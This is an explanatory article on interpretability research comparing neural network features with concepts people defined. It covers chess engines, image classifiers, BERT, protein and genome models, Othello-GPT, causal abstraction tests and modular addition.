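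So the network may have learned the players' concept of king safety without learning the programmers' definition of it. Pálsson and Björnsson say that the network clearly understands king safety, since otherwise it couldn't evaluate attacks correctly, but their evidence for this stronger claim is weaker. They inspected selected positions where the evaluations disagreed, and did not find a quantity inside the network that represents king danger. The network might instead recognise hundreds of narrower patterns, such as a queen and knight near a castled king, and evaluate attacks correctly without ever combining these patterns into one number. Probing the network for a better definition of danger, such as whether a deep search finds a forced mate, would help distinguish these possibilities.

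### Threats without search

In the same positions, the network detected threats that take several moves to carry out, including forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handwritten evaluation needs a search to find them.

McGrath and colleagues had noticed similar abilities in AlphaZero and attributed them to its learning to predict moves and results together. Stockfish's network outputs only a score, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn to detect such threats without learning to predict moves. The training data is a likely source of the skill, because if a search finds that a fork wins a rook, the score the network has to predict already includes the value of the rook.

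In November 2025 the developers added inputs for threats, meaning pairs of pieces where one attacks the other's square (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). In the example position, White's knight on g5 and Black's pawn on f7 are one such pair. The older inputs describe each piece only in relation to a king, so the small later layers had to compute which pieces attack each other. On one type of processor, the new version was about 14 Elo points stronger.

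These inputs became part of Stockfish 18 in 2026. The current version, Stockfish 19, drops the redundant ones, adds inputs for pairs of pawns, and again uses a single network for all positions.

The old threats term was also based on attacks on pieces, but its programmers decided which attacks counted and how many points each was worth. The new inputs only record the attacks, and training determines their value. Features defined by people can therefore make the engine stronger. In the full handwritten evaluation, which held Stockfish back by about 90 rating points in 2020, people had also chosen how to combine the features.

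## Known features in vision, language and biology networks

Features are unusually easy to compare in chess, because its rules are exact and code can compute most of its concepts from the board. Specialists in several other fields had also named the important features before neural networks learned the tasks. Programmers wrote software to find edges and curves in images, linguists defined parts of speech, and biologists catalogued the working parts of proteins. Networks in all three fields have features that match some of these. The significance of a match depends on what the network learned from and how widely the researchers searched for it.

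### Curve detectors in an image classifier

The most closely studied case is a group of ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that these neurons detect curves. Each one responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. In his talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares interpreting a network to reading a program whose variables, such as "is_curve" and "is_wheel", have lost their definitions. A researcher has to work out what each neuron stands for before the weights between neurons make sense.

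The curve neurons build on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. If the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up the evidence for short pieces of curve along the path of the whole curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they lower the total. Neurons in the next layer combine the results to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

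In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined one of the ten neurons in detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His categories were curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images with no curve. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but these are rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases.

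To allow for this, the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives its share of the neuron's total output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of that total. The team thinks most of the rest comes from noisy images and from faint curves that Cammarata missed. A check of which parts of the images had activated the neuron revealed some faint curves.

Drawings gave clearer results. A simple curve could raise the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, whatever the colour or brightness, while sharp angles had a weaker effect. But barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. We can therefore use the word "curve" to predict when the neuron is active, but only roughly how active it is.

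In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested whether they understood how the neurons work by building a small network and setting all its weights by hand to follow the procedure they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the learned ones, across a range of sizes and orientations.

This is better evidence than a successful probe, because it concerns the procedure as well as the information. It would be stronger still if the team had written their version before studying the network. They also describe curve detection in natural images as an arguably unsolved problem for classical software. So the experiment shows that people can understand and copy a learned procedure, not that the network found one that programmers already used. Drawn curves are also much simpler than photographs. A stricter test would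 replace InceptionV1's learned curve detectors with the handmade ones and measure how well the network still classifies photographs.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1 also has a car neuron that works much as a programmer might expect, responding to wheels in the lower part of its view and windows in the upper part. In the next layer, the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons. Because a car and a dog rarely appear in the same spot, later layers can usually distinguish which one caused the activity.

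This is an example of superposition in an ordinary network, though the evidence comes from inspecting weights and images, not from a proof. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it as strongly as possible show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no property common to all three.

Mixed neurons make it much harder to read a network as a program. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse dictionaries to split some mixed neurons into features with a single meaning. These dictionaries are sets of features learned from a network's activations without labels, with only a few features active at once. They also revealed additional curve features for orientations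 that the known curve neurons had covered poorly.

Some features in InceptionV1 had no name before researchers found them there. One family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such a feature, but found it simple once they understood it. A search for known concepts would have missed it, so counting matches with known concepts can understate how much of a network people could understand.

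### BERT and the classical language pipeline

Classical language software usually analysed a sentence in a series of steps, each using the results of the one before. In the sentence "Maria told Anna in Paris that she had won," a tagger labels "told" as a verb, and a parser identifies "Maria" as its subject. The next program identifies "Paris" as a place name. Another assigns semantic roles, with Maria as the speaker and Anna as the listener. The last step, coreference resolution, determines whether "she" refers to Maria or Anna.

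Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the steps of that pipeline in BERT, a language model that Google trained mainly to fill in missing words. They used probes to find which layers carry the information for each step. On average, the steps appeared in the classical order: parts of speech, parsing, names, semantic roles and coreference.

BERT did not follow the classical order for every sentence. Tenney and colleagues found that it could postpone an ambiguous decision, or revise an early one using information from a later stage. A strict pipeline can't do this because its tagger finishes before the later programs start. So even on the original evidence, BERT has the pipeline's features but does not fully follow its procedure.

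The average order could also have a simpler cause. The neighbouring words are often enough to identify a word's part of speech, but a pronoun may refer to a name that is 20 words away. If BERT combines nearby words in its early layers and distant words in later ones, probes will find parts of speech first and coreference last, even if BERT never uses parts of speech to work out what a pronoun refers to. Showing that one step uses the output of the previous one would require an intervention.

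Other researchers soon questioned the claim. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) describes factors that influence which step seems to come first, and Niu, Lu and Penn asked in 2022 whether BERT rediscovers a classical pipeline at all. BERT is also far smaller than today's chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word, so the order of steps across its layers may not carry over to them.

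### Protein features and the Swiss-Prot database

Biology allows a larger comparison, because biologists have recorded the known features of proteins in public databases. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, and their training data contains no descriptions of what the proteins do.

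In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of the protein language model ESM-2, with six layers of 320 neurons each. For each layer, they trained a sparse dictionary of 10,240 features on activations from five million proteins. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein descriptions. The concepts include binding sites, chemical bonds and domains (distinct functional or structural units of a protein).

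They scored each pair of feature and concept with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls on amino acids with the right annotation. Recall normally means the share of annotated amino acids on which the feature is active, but Simon and Zou counted whole domains. The choice makes a large difference for one of their features, which is active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. The feature is never active elsewhere in the test proteins, so its precision is 1. Counting every amino acid gives it a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. Counting a domain as found when the feature is active anywhere inside it raises both to 1.

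This scoring is fair to features that are narrower than the database's concepts, but lenient towards broader ones. Simon and Zou accepted a match if F1 was above 0.5, so a feature active in every annotated domain could match even if almost two thirds of its activity lay outside the concept. For example, three features matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first was specific to that family, but the other two responded to barrels of this type more generally.

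| What Simon and Zou compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in any layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features of ESM-2 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Single neurons of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
| Dictionary features of ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou take the gap between the first two rows as strong evidence of superposition. The dictionary has 55 times as many matches as the neurons, but it also has 32 times as many features, so matches rise only from 14% to 25% of the total. The increase from 15 to 143 different concepts is more convincing, although a larger set of features also has more chances to match a rare concept.

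The true share of features with a name is lower than 25%. The figure of 2,548 appears to count feature–concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts is counted twice. Simon and Zou say that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features.

Some of the unnamed features may still be understandable. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and had it describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. Across about 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. The quality of the descriptions depended very little on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot.

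The Swiss-Prot database also has gaps, and a feature that seems wrong can reveal one. One feature marks the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein that has no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern for that protein.

### Genome and single-cell models

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on the DNA of organisms across all domains of life. *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a sparse dictionary for the model contains features for protein-coding DNA, for common shapes within proteins, and for prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into the genomes of bacteria. The paper on the model, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, also reports features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of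 genes. These are selected examples. Goodfire also selected the layer, first looking at several and then studying the one with the most interesting biological features.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* gives a more systematic result. In 42 of 55 tests on human genome annotations, dictionary features matched the concept better than Evo 2's raw activations did, and 26 of them had an F1 above 0.7. This result measures how many concepts have a good feature, so it isn't directly comparable to the figure of less than 20% for ESM-2, which is the share of features that match a concept. A dictionary could have good features for most of the tested concepts even if most of its features had no name.

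A feature's name may also describe it accurately on only some data. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested Evo 2's prophage feature on a new set of genomes. The feature was active exactly where the prophages were in some genomes, but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2.

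In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. For each feature, he tested whether the 20 genes that activated it most strongly overlapped with any known group of genes in five databases more than chance would predict. At least one group matched for 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527 features.

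These shares are higher than the one for ESM-2, but the test is easier to pass. A feature only has to overlap with any one of a very large number of gene groups more than chance would predict. Geneformer's 43,241 matched features had 336,067 matches, an average of nearly eight each, so a matched feature often has several possible names.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the features reflect which genes are known to control others. He used data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene changed at least one of Geneformer's features in 92 of 100 cases. Of the suppressed genes, 48 were known regulators, which switch other genes on or off, but the changed features corresponded to the genes that the regulator controls in only three of these cases. With a dictionary trained on more types of tissue, the number rose to five.

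He concludes that these models have learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which gene controls which. The database of regulators he used is incomplete, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Still, Geneformer seems to share many of biologists' categories but not their causal rules, much as BERT seems to share linguists' categories without strictly following their pipeline.

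### Human data and labels

InceptionV1 and BERT, unlike AlphaZero, learned from data that people made or labelled, so some of the matches are weaker evidence that networks find these features on their own. ImageNet's categories include about a hundred breeds of dog, which probably explains why InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs, including separate ones for heads that face left and right.

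The labels can't explain the curve neurons so easily, because the training categories have little to do with curves. Networks trained to recognise scenes instead of objects also have curve detectors. People may still have influenced these neurons, because they took the photographs and made many of the objects in them. The curve neurons respond slightly to short lines that cross a curve at right angles. One explanation Cammarata and colleagues consider is that wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim.

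The concept and the data are even harder to separate in language. BERT was originally trained without grammatical labels, but the people who wrote its training text followed grammar.

Protein and genome models avoid most of this problem because evolution produced their data. But biologists define many protein families by similarities between sequences, and a model trained on sequences learns similarities too. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns that evolution has preserved, rather than the physics of protein folding. So when a feature matches a protein family, the model may have grouped the same sequences as the biologists without representing what those proteins do.

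### Searching thousands of features for a match

The other main problem is that matches can arise by chance. Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with 433 concepts in each layer, which makes more than 4.4 million pairs. If an unrelated feature and concept had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0.5, the search would produce about 440 false matches per layer, each of which would look reasonable on its own.

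Simon and Zou guarded against this by splitting 50,000 proteins in half. They searched for matches in one half and kept only those that also scored above 0.5 in the other. In the invented example, an accidental match has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the second test, so the expected number of false matches falls from about 440 to 0.04.

Testing on new data does not rule out a false match that has a systematic cause. For example, disulfide bonds link pairs of the amino acid cysteine, so a feature that is active on every cysteine will find nearly all of these bonds. If more than a third of the cysteines in the database belonged to annotated bonds, the feature would pass as a bond detector in both halves of the data, although it detects only cysteine. Researchers can find such cases by running the same search on an untrained network.

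### What untrained networks score

Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, trained new dictionaries on the shuffled network and repeated the search. They found no features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds that matched a single type of amino acid. As with the untrained version of AlphaZero's network, the activations still carry information about the input, so a dictionary can recover the identity of each amino acid from them. Recognising a binding site usually requires combining information about many amino acids, which a shuffled network is unlikely to do usefully.

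The comparison slightly favored the real network, because the researchers trained 20 dictionaries per layer for it and kept the one that matched the concepts best, while for the shuffled network they chose from six. This difference is very unlikely to explain why the real network had 2,548 matches and the shuffled network had none. The database matches in ESM-2 therefore reflect something the model learned.

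Automatic scores for how well a description predicts a feature are less reliable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. A feature that is active on a single amino acid or word is easy to describe, so it can get a high score even if the network has learned nothing. This makes the correlation of 0.72 for Claude's descriptions of ESM-2's features hard to interpret, because the comparison with shuffled weights was done for database matches and not for these descriptions.

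Researchers can also keep the trained network and make the dictionary partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such dictionaries do almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability (compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionaries), 0.69 when used as probes (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on a test of editing the network's behaviour (compared with 0.72). A dictionary can therefore do well on all three measures even if many of its features are not ones the network uses.

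## When a feature is used and not merely present

Probes and searches for matches with a database can both find information that a network never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene on the activations. Board games suit these experiments because the rules determine which moves should become legal or illegal after each change.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network uses the threat of mate on h7 in the example position. The researcher needs a second position without the threat, such as the same one with White's knight on f3 instead of g5. The researcher first runs the network on the position with the threat and stores its activations at one layer. The researcher then runs the network on the position without the threat, replaces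 some of the activations at that layer with the stored ones, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the network now rates White's chances higher, as it would if the threat were real, the replaced activations carry information about the threat that later layers use.

Replacing the whole layer would reproduce the output for the original position. The experiment is informative only if the researcher replaces a small part of the layer, such as one neuron or one direction, and the output still changes as predicted.

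Steering needs no second input. The researcher adds a direction to the activations:

x′ = x + αd

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. The direction can come from a probe, from the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs, or from a sparse dictionary.

Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Patching and steering show that a feature can affect the output, while ablation tests whether the network can produce the same output without it.

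### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's other discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A programmer might store the board as 64 variables, each with the value black, white or empty, and update them after every move.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or the rules. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned to predict which moves are legal, not which are good. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The team also trained a version without the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. That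 version's error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Non-linear probes (small neural networks) were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. They were wrong more than 25% of the time on the untrained network, so the probes' own computation can't fully explain their accuracy, and training must have put the board into a more accessible form.

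To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's reading for one square changed, say from white to black. They worked out the legal moves on the edited board and compared them with the same number of top predictions from the network. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edited network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

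### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for one trained on black and white.

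A short calculation shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe that reads *m* and *t* computes w₁m + w₂t + b, and this sum should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

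w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0.

Adding the two inequalities for black gives 2b > 0, and adding the two for white gives 2b < 0, so no choice of weights works for a linear probe. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying *m* by *t*.

Steering confirmed that the network uses the new variable. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations at every layer, and the network made an average of 0.10 errors on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the network averaged 0.02 errors. Vector addition therefore worked about as well as the repeated adjustments that Li and colleagues had needed.

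A network can hold the same information as a program but in a different variable. The variable here is a sensible one, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players, and a programmer could have chosen it too. Anyone who had used a linear probe to look only for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network does not track the board. Linear probes may have missed some chess concepts in AlphaZero for the same reason.

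*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicts each square from simple facts about the list of moves, such as who last played on the square and how long ago, without working out which discs had been flipped. This baseline was right about 80% of the time, so even a probe that matched it would give no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for black and white on the same network was right only 74.5% of the time. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

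### How Othello-GPT computes the board

An Othello program would replay the game one move at a time, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that this information affects its predictions. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network still uses the board at this stage, since edits to its board representation in late positions left only 0.11 errors on average, but it seems to have other ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty.

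*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network computes the board with many independent local rules. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player, who is now the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. Some neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and single neurons in three of the later layers detect 75.2% of them almost perfectly.

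Some readers of the report doubted that local rules and an algorithm are alternatives. When an ordinary program checks for legal moves, the processor also runs a long series of local checks. If a network ran them all at once, it could look like a pile of unrelated rules even though one short description generated them all.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far short rules can explain the network. For each neuron, the team fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the eight layers, these trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons with an r² above 0.7. The team then switched off the neurons whose rules covered a particular way of making a move legal. For moves outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below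 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where the move was legal in that way, compared with 0.76% of positions where it was legal in another way.

The tenfold difference suggests that the neurons do what their rules describe. But in most of these positions the network still gave the move a considerable probability, so something else must also contribute to that probability. Singh and colleagues note that other work has found mechanisms that track flipped discs without following such rules.

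The board seems to be a more stable feature than the rules that compute it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the original tests to seven kinds of language model and supports the view that they learn the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trains single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one pair, a move flips the trapped discs in standard Othello but removes them from the board in the other game. Probes trained on standard Othello could steer the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as probes trained on that game. The network therefore uses much the same variables for both games, although it has to update them differently.

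### A chess network trained on game transcripts

The results for Othello-GPT came from random games. Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on a version trained on about 130,000 games between people, perhaps because of the kind of games or their small number. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested a similar network on 16 million human chess games. The network reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. The larger of his two versions made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16.

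Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy on the trained network and 74.7% on an untrained one. Most squares are empty or still hold their original piece, which makes high accuracy easier. But *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that leaving out these squares lowers a linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

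Karvonen then erased pieces from the network's internal representation of the board. He chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Afterward, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the erased piece, compared with 40.5% before.

Part of this gain could come from merely discouraging moves of the erased piece, which the unedited network often made. The rise in moves that were illegal on the real board, from 0.1% to 14.6%, is better evidence. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to c2 as if the pawn were gone. Some of these moves must be mistakes, since 8% were illegal even on the edited board. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns.

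The network also represents the players' skill, which no list of moves states directly. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in games between weak players from the average in games between strong players, then steered the network with the difference. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, adding it raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. A likely explanation is that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the network continues with weak moves unless the steering counteracts this.

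Researchers can also use interventions to test for features that concern the future, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

### Testing a whole program

Editing one square tests one variable, while causal abstraction tests a whole program, including the steps that connect its variables. The researcher starts with a program and a map that assigns each of its variables to a separate part of the network. The researcher then picks two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the program on the base, but with one variable set to its value from the source. The network also runs on the base, with the matching part set to its value from the source. If the program and the network give the same output for every pair of inputs and every such swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

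Take a program that adds three numbers in two steps. It first computes s = a + b and then outputs s + c. A small network does the same task with two neurons:

h₁ = a + b + c
h₂ = a + b − c

Its output is simply h₁. The table shows the values for two inputs.

| Input (a, b, c) | s | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Source: (4, 6, 2) | 10 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

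If the program takes *s* from the source and *c* from the base, it outputs 10 + 3 = 13, and the network has to do the same.

Suppose the map assigns *s* to the neuron h₁. Swapping that neuron's value gives an output of 12 instead of the required 13, so this map fails. Now suppose the map assigns *s* to the average of the two neurons, (h₁ + h₂)/2, and *c* to half their difference, (h₁ − h₂)/2. The average from the source is 10 and the half-difference from the base is 3, which give h₁ = 13, h₂ = 7 and an output of 13. This map passes for all inputs, because the average always equals a + b and the half-difference always equals *c*.

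The test can also tell apart programs that always give the same answers. Another program might first compute *b* + *c* and then add *a*. If we replace its value of *b* + *c* with the source's value, 8, it outputs 1 + 8 = 9 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 2 + 8 = 10 for the base (2, 1, 3). But the network's activations are 6 and 0 for both bases, so any swap at this layer must give the same output for both, and no map can make this program fit.

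In other networks, both programs fit. Suppose a layer passes on *a*, *b* and *c* separately and the output adds them in a single step. One linear map can swap *a* + *b* while keeping *a* − *b* and *c* unchanged. Another can swap *b* + *c* while keeping *a* and *b* − *c* unchanged. Both maps pass the test for all inputs, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step. So a successful test does not identify a unique program, a problem that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated for real networks in 2025.

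Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so a common method, distributed alignment search, learns one. It starts with a random rotation of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the program's as often as possible. The network's weights don't change. The score is the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs for which the outputs match.

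*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Pythia, a family of open language models. In one test sentence, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text stops after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed program uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. If the researcher takes this variable's value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the model should continue with "Kristi" instead. In a fully trained model with 410 million weights, a linear map scored almost perfectly. Earlier in training, linear maps scored lower, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

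### When any program fits any network

The same study contains the main objection to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any program that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer
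- some pattern of activations at each layer produces each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the program's steps
- the network gives the right answers

Because each input produces its own pattern of activations, a complex enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the base and the source, look up what the program would output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The adding network is an exception only because it has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), which violates the assumption that different inputs produce different activations.

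The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found suitable maps by training. With non-linear maps, the program for the sentence about Juana and Kristi reached a perfect score on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the model with 410 million weights, the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

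A similar problem arose in a small network trained to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the scores for programs that compare the objects in each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the results of the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the scores were almost perfect in every layer, so the drop that had suggested a location disappeared.

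### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model using a variable that it stores in a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks do this, so a linear test could miss a real variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, but see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be in other cases.

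Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data, and the maps scored low. A map that picked out a variable for the order of the names should work for any names, but a lookup table would fail on new ones.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that linear maps can be misleading too. They tested an absurd grammar rule, in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". Pythia doesn't follow this rule, but a linear map can make it appear to.

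Suppose one activation *g* is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the network doesn't use it to choose the verb. Another activation *n* determines the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". Both nouns are singular, so *n* is −1 for both. A linear map can convert these activations to the coordinates *g* and *n* − *g*, which are −1 and 0 for "man". Replacing the first coordinate with its value for "woman" gives +1 and 0, and converting back gives *n* = 0 + 1 = +1. The network then continues the sentence about the man with "are". Changing the gender coordinate changes the verb only because the map mixes *g* into the second coordinate.

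The team found such a map for the Pythia model with a billion weights. It was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than the usual method.

Their other example is more worrying because it concerns a program that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, the program adds the final digits, records that it has to carry a one, and adds the one to the tens. If the recorded carry is replaced with the one from a sum that needs no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. It had joined a direction that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one to an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. A similar map could make the carry shift the answer by other amounts, which makes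 no sense in addition.

When the team ablated the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model hardly needs them, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The team also compared the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two could be aligned for a real rule of grammar, subject-verb agreement in number, but they were at right angles in the misleading cases.

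The board edits in Othello-GPT are less vulnerable to this criticism. Distributed alignment search trains a map to produce the desired outputs, so it can exploit accidental connections. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, yet edits along the directions they found correctly changed which moves the model predicted as legal, without further training. An accidental connection could explain one successful edit, but it is unlikely to explain accurate edits across the whole board.

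## Whether networks follow the procedures a programmer would write

A person or a simple program would add 27 and 64 column by column, so researchers looked for a carry inside Llama. But a network can get every answer right with a procedure that few programmers would write. Researchers have worked out one such procedure in detail in small networks trained on modular addition. Chess is a harder case because classical engines find good moves by searching, while a network that makes a single pass through its layers has no loop in which to search.

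### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, the modulus p. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. A programmer can write this in one line, `(a + b) % p`.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes over those training pairs, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

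The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. It represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Each number is *k* places past the one before, so consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when *k* is 1 and 14 places apart when *k* is 14.

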